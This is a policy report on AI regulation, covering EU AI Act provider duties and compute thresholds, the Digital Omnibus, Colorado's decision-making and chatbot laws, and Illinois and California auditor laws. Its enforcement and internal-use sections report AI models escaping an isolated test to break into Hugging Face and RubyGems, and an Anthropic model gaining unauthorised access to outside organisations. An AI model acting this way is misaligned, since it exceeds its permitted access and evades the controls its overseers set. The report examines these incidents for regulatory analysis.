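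Fining a company with no European office is difficult, so foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before supplying them there. The representative keeps the documents for ten years, answers officials' questions and must resign if the provider breaks the rules. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

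The Act also places duties on importers and distributors of high-risk systems. An importer is a company in the EU that places a foreign company's system on the market under the foreign company's name. It must check that the provider has done the conformity assessment, prepared the documents and appointed a representative. A distributor is any other company that passes the system on, such as a reseller, and has fewer checks to make. Both must hold back a system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules.

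The importer and distributor roles suit physical goods better than software. When a hospital subscribes to a system directly from a company in California, no importer checks it first. The definitions of both roles also cover only AI systems, so nobody has an importer's or distributor's duties for a general-purpose model.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an organisation that did not build a high-risk system can become its provider in three ways. Two of them can be illustrated with a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays, assuming it counts as high-risk. A company that sells the tool under its own name becomes the provider, although its contract with the original developer may divide the obligations differently. A hospital also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it in a way that the conformity assessment did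 not foresee and that affects whether it still meets the requirements.

The third way to become a provider is to change a system's purpose. If an employer sets up an ordinary writing assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant becomes a high-risk system and the employer becomes its provider. This puts the duty on the company that created the new danger. But the employer may know almost nothing about how the assistant works, so it would struggle to document the design or the training data by itself.

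The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, addresses this problem. The original provider stops being responsible for that particular system but must help the new provider by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. Companies that fail to do this can now be fined.

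The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A software company can do that with one sentence in its terms of use. An employer that ignores the sentence would have all of a provider's duties but no right under this article to the information it needs to meet them. The exception spares original providers from having to help customers they never wanted, but it also gives all of them a reason to add the sentence.

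A company can also become the provider of a general-purpose model that it did not train. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps the duties for a model that another company builds into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. In that case, the company that brings the product to Europe counts as the model's provider. This prevents a model from reaching Europe without a provider, but the new provider may be unable to describe training data it has never seen.

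### The one-third rule

Many companies fine-tune other developers' models, and a law that treated each of them as the provider of a new model would cover very many small firms. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

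Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold for a company that modifies it is

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

A company that kept training all the model's parameters would need about 5.2 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold, a third as many as Meta used. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which is a lot of text for most businesses, takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold. Even fine-tuning with 14 percent of the original compute, the high end of Heim and Koessler's estimates, would reach less than half the threshold.

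The cost of crossing the threshold depends on the size of the original model. The figures below assume the same H100 chips as before, running at 40 percent of full speed and rented for $2 an hour:

| Original model | Original training compute | One third | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $18 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.5 million |
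| A model at 10²³ | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | $46,000 |

The last row matters because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video. When the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A start-up could become a provider by retraining one of the smallest of these models for the price of a car, while a company that spends $10 million adapting Llama 3.1 405B would not.

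Few companies that adapt the largest models will reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Those that do become providers have a lighter burden than the original developer, because their duties cover only the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

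The rule relies on the compute used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Stripping the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model takes far less compute than training it, so a company could make the model much more dangerous and stay well below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication. But the figure is far easier to apply than the general test, and most companies will probably rely on it.

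The rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything this developer builds from the same pretraining run remains the same model, however much further training it does, so its duties continue through each update. The Commission will base its enforcement on the Commission's guidelines, but they are not binding (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025), so a court could read the Act differently.

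### Open weights and combined products

The provider of an open-weight model does not have to write technical documentation for officials or give information about the model to companies that build on it, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

The model must also be open, which means that its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it, and that the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or restrict companies with very many users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so the model would not qualify even if its training compute were lower.

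The exemption exists because anyone can study an open model. This is true of its weights but much less so of its training data, which developers need not publish. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw an open model, but this will not remove copies people have already downloaded.

Under the Act, each model and each system is meant to have one provider, but some harms arise only when several products work together. Suppose a hospital connects its transcription app to a scheduling agent from another company. The app wrongly records that a patient has recovered, and the agent cancels the patient's next scan. Each product may have met every requirement that applied to it, and neither company supplied the combination. The hospital might count as the provider of a new system it put together for its own use, but only if officials regard the connected products as one system.

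Article 25 partly addresses this problem for high-risk systems. The provider must have a written agreement with each supplier of the system's components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of components. Companies that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, unless those tools are general-purpose models. These agreements help when the provider has chosen the components, as the app company did, but not when the customer makes the connection later.

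### Models that stay inside the company

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which means deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that the company meant to keep isolated, so the incident doesn't clearly count as real-world testing. Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents. Other laws determine whether the break-in was lawful, but whether OpenAI had duties under the AI Act depends on how officials and courts interpret "placing on the market".

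On the narrow reading, a company that uses a model only internally has not supplied it to anyone, so the company is not the model's provider. The rule on starting to use one's own product applies to systems, and legislators did not extend it to models, though they could have. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" and says there is no clear consensus about models still in testing.

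The broad reading relies on recital 97. Under that recital, the Act's duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption would be unnecessary if internal use never counted as placing a model on the market. It suggests that a company places an unreleased model on the market when it uses the model to run a service for European customers or to decide which Europeans to hire. The Commission's guidelines take this view. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that what stays in-house is outside the law.

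The Commission also told Soares that a provider's duties to manage systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pretraining run. This fits the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission, which often falls long before release. But these duties apply only to a provider, and the definition of a provider requires supply. The lifecycle argument is therefore convincing for a model that the company later releases, but much less so for one it never releases.

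A recital can help a judge interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that a company has never supplied and uses only for research. The broad reading is more persuasive when the model supports a service in the EU, or when an unreleased version comes from the same pretraining run as a model already on the market, because the guidelines treat those two as one model. Many test versions at the big developers may fall into this last group, though outsiders seldom know which pretraining run a version came from.

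This leaves out one of the cases that most worry safety researchers, in which a company keeps its strongest model private and uses it to develop the next one. If the company does this in California, it is hard to argue that the company has supplied the model in the EU. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

### Enforcement since August 2026

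The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, a year after providers' duties began. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

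The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. A news report that Soares cites says the requests went to more than 30 companies. The requests covered how the companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. The office has also set up a complaint form, a whistleblower channel and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An app company could use the last of these if its model supplier withholds information.

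In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said the Act was "fully enforced", which is inaccurate because the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Soares adds that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If so, the Commission believes the Act covers at least some accidents during testing.

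The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, reports that the office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen said the subjects included security, outside evaluation and monitoring. These are much the same subjects as in August, so the two accounts may partly describe the same requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape a test.

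These requests are a modest start, and the office's strongest powers do not suit this kind of incident. Taking a model off the market achieves nothing if the company never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. An order to reduce the risk, such as by cutting test models off from the internet, would be more useful, but the office could issue one only if the Act covers the model.

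Staffing is another limit. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The 2026 amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but does not set a number.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed the rules for systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring, by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028. The official reason is that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their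 contact point for market surveillance (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The postponed rules include those for importers and distributors and Article 25, so an employer that turns a writing assistant into a hiring tool today does not yet take on a provider's duties for a high-risk system. The postponement does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, including the Commission's one-third guideline.

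The Omnibus also clarifies what happens to systems already on sale. If a company has lawfully supplied one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep supplying identical units without complying with those rules. For example, a company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without complying. It loses this protection if it significantly changes the design, which most software companies eventually do. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Any trigger based on market entry needs a rule for older products, but this one rewards companies for releasing systems early and avoiding significant improvements.

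Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not supply a system designed to produce such images, or one that can easily produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce them. A company that uses an ordinary image generator for advertising therefore doesn't break the ban, even if the generator's developer left out a safeguard.

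The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, including the big developers' own chatbots. For these systems, the office can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until a company complies. The change fits the supply chain better than the old division of responsibility, since the same engineers often work on both the model and the chatbot.

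The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. This criticism is largely fair for the rules on high-risk systems, because most of the requirements Raposo considers excessive will still take effect, only later. It is less fair for the new ban, the AI Office's added powers and the duty to help a new provider, which all change what companies must do.

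### China's public-service trigger

China also attaches duties to supply but defines supply more narrowly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and be filed with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this includes most public chatbots, and companies complete the filing before launch. The EU has no comparable approval step for general-purpose models, so their providers can release them without waiting for an answer from the AI Office.

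The Chinese measures are also clearer about internal work. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore use a powerful unreleased model in its own research without filing it under these measures, however dangerous the model might be. Unlike a developer in Europe, it doesn't have to work out whether its internal use is essential to a service it sells.

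## Use in important decisions: Colorado's law on deployers

The EU and China attach most of their duties to the supply of a product, but legislators can also attach duties to its use. A use-based trigger depends on whether someone uses a model to decide, for example, who gets a job, regardless of how much compute the model took to train or how much money its developer makes. The EU AI Act partly works this way, since its list of high-risk purposes includes hiring, but Colorado based a whole statute on use. The state passed that statute in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had applied. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

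### The 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, a job, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help.

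An AI system was a substantial factor if its output helped with the decision and could have changed it. The law therefore covered a bank even if a loan officer made the final decision after reading an AI system's score. It did not cover a video game, regardless of the size of the model the game used.

The law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Deployers and developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from it. A deployer also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell people before using a system to help make a decision about them. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.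 A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the Attorney General.

Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for these assessments, including a summary of the training data and a description of how the developer had tested the system for discrimination.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could be exempt from the requirements for a risk-management programme, an impact assessment and a public summary of their systems. To qualify, a firm had to use the system as its developer intended, not train it on the firm's own data, and pass on any impact assessment the developer had supplied. The system also had to keep learning from other sources of data. On a literal reading, a small firm whose tool did not learn at all after delivery would not have qualified, which was probably a drafting mistake.

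### Why Colorado replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He called a special session in August 2025, worried about the costs for businesses and state and local governments. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that legislators could not agree on amendments. The Colorado General Assembly instead passed *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

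A working group that Polis had set up then drafted a replacement. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a shift from detailed rules on how companies manage AI to notices, explanations and human review. Pressure also came from outside the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay parts of its own act.

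Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could also delay the new law.

The 2024 law never applied, so there is no evidence on whether it would have reduced discrimination or cost as much as its critics feared.

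### The law that starts in January 2027

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for a decision about someone. It keeps the earlier list of decisions but drops legal services. The duties apply when the output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A tool that only summarises, translates or organises information for a person to review does not count.

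The new law has no exemption for small firms, but it asks less of everyone:

| Deployer's duty | 2024 law, 50 or more employees | 2024 law, small-firm exemption | 2026 law, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Assess the system's impact every year | Yes | No | No |
| Give notice before a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
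| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Report discrimination to the state | Yes | Yes | No |

Deployers and developers must still obey Colorado's older laws against discrimination.

"Materially influence" is hard to measure because it depends partly on how a human reviewer reached a decision. The Attorney General is writing rules to clarify it. Under an October draft, officials would presume that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut this, for example by showing that its reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making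 Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool would trigger it. But without some presumption, a company could have an employee approve every score and claim that a human had decided. The draft seems reasonable for a duty to give notice and explanations, because providing them unnecessarily costs a company fairly little.

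California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, have a much narrower trigger. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only if a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. They also exempt businesses with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue, unless they handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing it. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wants Colorado to narrow its trigger too, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups have asked the Attorney General for stronger rules.

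Only the Attorney General can enforce the 2026 act. Until 2030, a company that can fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act gives the state's Department of Law an extra $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the department will need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that could cover any employer, landlord, lender or college in the state, so enforcement will probably depend on complaints.

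### A 40-person firm and its screening tool

Suppose an engineering firm in Denver with 40 employees buys a tool to screen job applicants. The firm receives 300 applications for one job, and the tool scores them all. The firm interviews the 30 highest-scoring applicants and rejects the other 270.

Under the 2026 act, the firm must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, which it can do with a prominent notice on the application page. Within 30 days of the decision, it must send each of the 270 a plain description of the decision, the tool's part in it, and their rights. Anyone who asks can learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has told the firm. The firm must keep records for three years to show that it complied.

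A rejected applicant can have a wrong graduation date corrected, but not the score. The applicant can also ask for a human to review the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and look at the relevant evidence, such as the application, rather than simply accept the score. If one in twenty rejected applicants asks for a review and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take the firm about seven hours.

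A firm of this size can manage these tasks, but it can't find out by itself whether the tool is fair. Suppose that 30 of the 300 applicants belong to an ethnic minority and only one of them gets an interview. If every applicant had the same 10 percent chance, three of the 30 would get one on average. But one or none would still get through about 18 percent of the time by chance:

0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.18

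The result is therefore weak evidence of discrimination. A supplier with a thousand such customers could compare the scores of 30,000 minority applicants with everyone else's. If only one in 30 of the minority applicants scored well enough for an interview, chance could not explain the difference. The supplier would need to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, but it could run a test that no single small customer could.

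The supplier also knows what data it trained the tool on, how the tool weighs facts and when an update changed its behaviour. The 2026 act requires the supplier to describe the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to give notice of important updates. The supplier can withhold trade secrets if it tells the firm so. But the act no longer requires the supplier to explain how it tested for discrimination, so a supplier that has never checked for discrimination has little to disclose about it.

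The October draft rules would put more of this burden on the firm. According to Crenshaw, the firm would have to name each source of personal data, and officials would presume that it knew where its supplier got the data. Crenshaw calls this infeasible, and the objection is strong for a 40-person firm because the statute requires it to disclose only what the developer provides. The presumption might encourage firms to demand better contracts, but a customer this small has little bargaining power. The August draft has a more promising idea. According to Byte Back (2026), it extended duties to "midstream developers", the firms between the original developer and the deployer.

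The act's rules on liability may do more to make suppliers test their tools. If a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the firm and the supplier by how much each contributed. The supplier can be liable only if the firm used the tool as the supplier intended or agreed. The act also voids contract clauses that require one party to cover liability for the other's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a supplier can't use its standard contract to pass the cost of a biased tool to its customers.

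### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for deployers of hiring tools to December 2027. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people with enough authority in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

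Some deployers must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A 40-person engineering firm in Lyon that used the screening tool would not have to do this.

The firm in Lyon would have less reason than the one in Denver to worry about hidden faults in the tool, because the EU Act requires the provider to examine it for bias and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The Act also requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents and any reason they have to think the system is dangerous. Colorado's 2026 act has no similar duty, so suppliers may never learn what went wrong at their customers' firms.

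An employer that turns a general writing assistant into a hiring tool can become a provider under the EU Act. In Colorado it would usually remain only a deployer, because the 2026 act doesn't treat a company as a developer if it builds a tool for its own use.

### Operators of consumer chatbots

A chatbot can harm someone without making a decision about them, for example by encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on it or responding badly to a message about suicide. Colorado's 2026 act on important decisions mostly leaves out chatbots that only answer questions and generate content, so legislators passed a separate Chatbot Safety Act in the same session. Both acts take effect on January 1, 2027.

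According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators must estimate users' ages and tell users they are talking to an AI. They must protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. They may not present a chatbot's answers as equivalent to the services of a licensed professional. Operators must also report to the Attorney General every year.

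California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers a narrower group of "companion" chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. It leaves out bots that companies use only for customer service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Colorado's act on automated decisions, by contrast, creates no new right to sue.

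Placing the duty on the operator makes sense because the operator controls the accounts, the interface and the chatbot's instructions. The biggest operators also train their own models, so they know much more about them than an employer knows about a screening tool. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model has less control, because an update to that model could change how the app responds to a suicidal user.

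### The case for regulating use and its limits

The best argument for a use-based trigger is that much of the harm from AI depends on context. A recruiter can use the same language model to write a job advertisement or to reject applicants. Only the second use can unfairly deny someone a job, and the employer knows which use it has chosen.

Legislators can also rely on regulators who already know the field. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms don't have to meet the 2026 act's requirements in their insurance work. A lender can use the notice already required by federal credit law if it contains the information the act requires. Hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except in employment decisions. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, describes two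 narrower laws from the same session. One regulates how health insurers use AI to review treatment and bars mental-health providers from billing for services an AI system provides, and the other restricts AI in psychotherapy.

Developers of general tools also benefit, because they don't have to prepare documents for every decision a customer might make. Colorado's act does not cover a chatbot if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. But this exemption has the same weakness as the similar one in the EU Act. If an employer ignored the terms and set up the chatbot to rank applicants, the employer would probably have a deployer's duties, but the developer would not have to give it any documents.

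A use-based trigger also spreads duties across thousands of organisations. A regulator can meet the staff of a few frontier developers, but it can't visit every business that uses AI to screen job applicants. If a popular hiring tool has a fault, each customer may have to discover it separately, even though the supplier could fix it once for all of them.

A more fundamental limit is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model for a listed purpose. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test and made no decision about anyone's job, loan or home. Stealing a model's weights or asking a model for help with a pathogen doesn't involve such a decision either. Colorado's legislators did not write the act for these dangers. This is a reason to doubt that regulating use is enough, but not a reason to oppose doing it alongside rules for frontier developers.

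Legislators also have to update the list as people find new uses. Vivek reports that Colorado's legislature passed a separate bill in 2026 restricting the use of surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, but Polis vetoed it.

### When an agent chooses the tool

Use-based laws depend on an organisation knowing what it is using AI for. This is less certain with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Reed and colleagues distinguish between goal autonomy and solution autonomy. The user sets the goal, but the agent decides how to reach it, and may use other software or agents to do so.

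Suppose the manager of the Denver firm tells a general office agent to find five people to interview. The agent starts by summarising the 300 applications, a step Colorado's 2026 act does not cover. The act applies once the agent sends the applications to an outside scoring service and rejects everyone but the top five. The same product therefore becomes subject to the act partway through a task, even though nobody at the firm decided to buy a screening tool.

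The firm should have notified applicants before the scoring began, but it didn't know that scoring would happen. It may not know the service's name or version either. If the scoring service's developer didn't know that the agent was using the service in a hiring system, the developer may have no duties under the act. The agent's supplier may also be exempt if its terms forbid such uses.

This makes it harder to apply the distinction that Reed and colleagues draw between a deployer, which adapts a model for a particular purpose, and a user, which only runs the finished system. Traditionally, a software company would choose the components of a hiring system and fit them together. Here the agent did that in response to one sentence from a manager. The firm has in effect commissioned a new hiring system that it lacks the skills to check.

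Explaining the decision afterwards is also difficult. The firm could ask the agent why it rejected someone, but Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's account of its reasoning may be plausible yet untrue. If the firm copied that account into its letter, the applicant might receive a clear but false explanation. A log of the agent's actions would be better evidence, because it could at least show which service produced the scores and when.

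Legislators could address part of the problem by making the duties begin when an organisation gives an agent authority over hiring, lending or another listed decision, whichever tools the agent later chooses. The organisation would know when it had done this and could post its notice before the agent opened the first application.

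## Independent auditors: the Illinois and California laws of 2026

Under Colorado's law, an employer relies on its supplier's description of a screening tool, and under California's SB 53, the state relies on a developer's account of how it follows its own safety framework. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws that use outside auditors to check what developers say. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor. California regulates anyone who offers to do certain AI audits but does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

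Car inspections work in a similar way. One law can require drivers to have their cars inspected every year, and another can license the mechanics who inspect them. Drivers could choose a careless mechanic if there were no licensing law, but licensing alone wouldn't give them a reason to get an inspection.

### Illinois: the duty to hire an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The act made Illinois the third state with a law on frontier AI and the first to require yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of it follows California's and New York's laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

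The audit duty covers companies that exceed SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue and that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. Audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin on April 1. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts in January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would at first have little compliance with Illinois law to examine.

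The auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act. Since the act requires a company to follow its own framework, much of the work will be comparing what the company promised with what its records show. The lead auditor signs a report, which must describe any material deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

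The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how difficult this could be. An auditor would have had to decide whether the framework's ambiguous wording required the missing safeguards. The auditor would also have had to judge, without a definitive test, whether the model could work independently for long periods.

The developer chooses the auditor, who must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result.

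An auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but doesn't have to send it to the state.

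Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor's finding doesn't lead to a fine by itself, but it could give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a lawsuit.

Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the audited company still writes the framework that the auditor uses to judge it.

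### California: duties on the auditor

California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it in 2025 and did not restore it in 2026. Instead, they passed two laws about auditors, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The first law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2029 to set it up. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An auditor must pay a yearly fee, list the California laws it audits under, and describe its methods and any standards it uses. Auditors do not have to pass an examination to register, and the register must state that a listing is not an endorsement.

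Registered auditors must follow independence rules. They may not audit a system or control that they helped design or run. Someone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before taking part in it. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

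The auditor's report must state the audit's scope, its results and possible remedies for any deficiency. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any evidence or access the auditor did not get. This should make it harder to present a narrow audit as a thorough one. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms meet AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state's accountancy board. Other auditors can lose their registration after a chance to fix or contest the problem, and the agency can refer them to the Attorney General. The act sets no specific penalty for auditors who never register, though the Attorney General could probably sue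 them under the state's unfair competition law.

The second law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), a term that federal bills also use. In California, an IVO is an auditor that the state has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to develop the criteria by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO can charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

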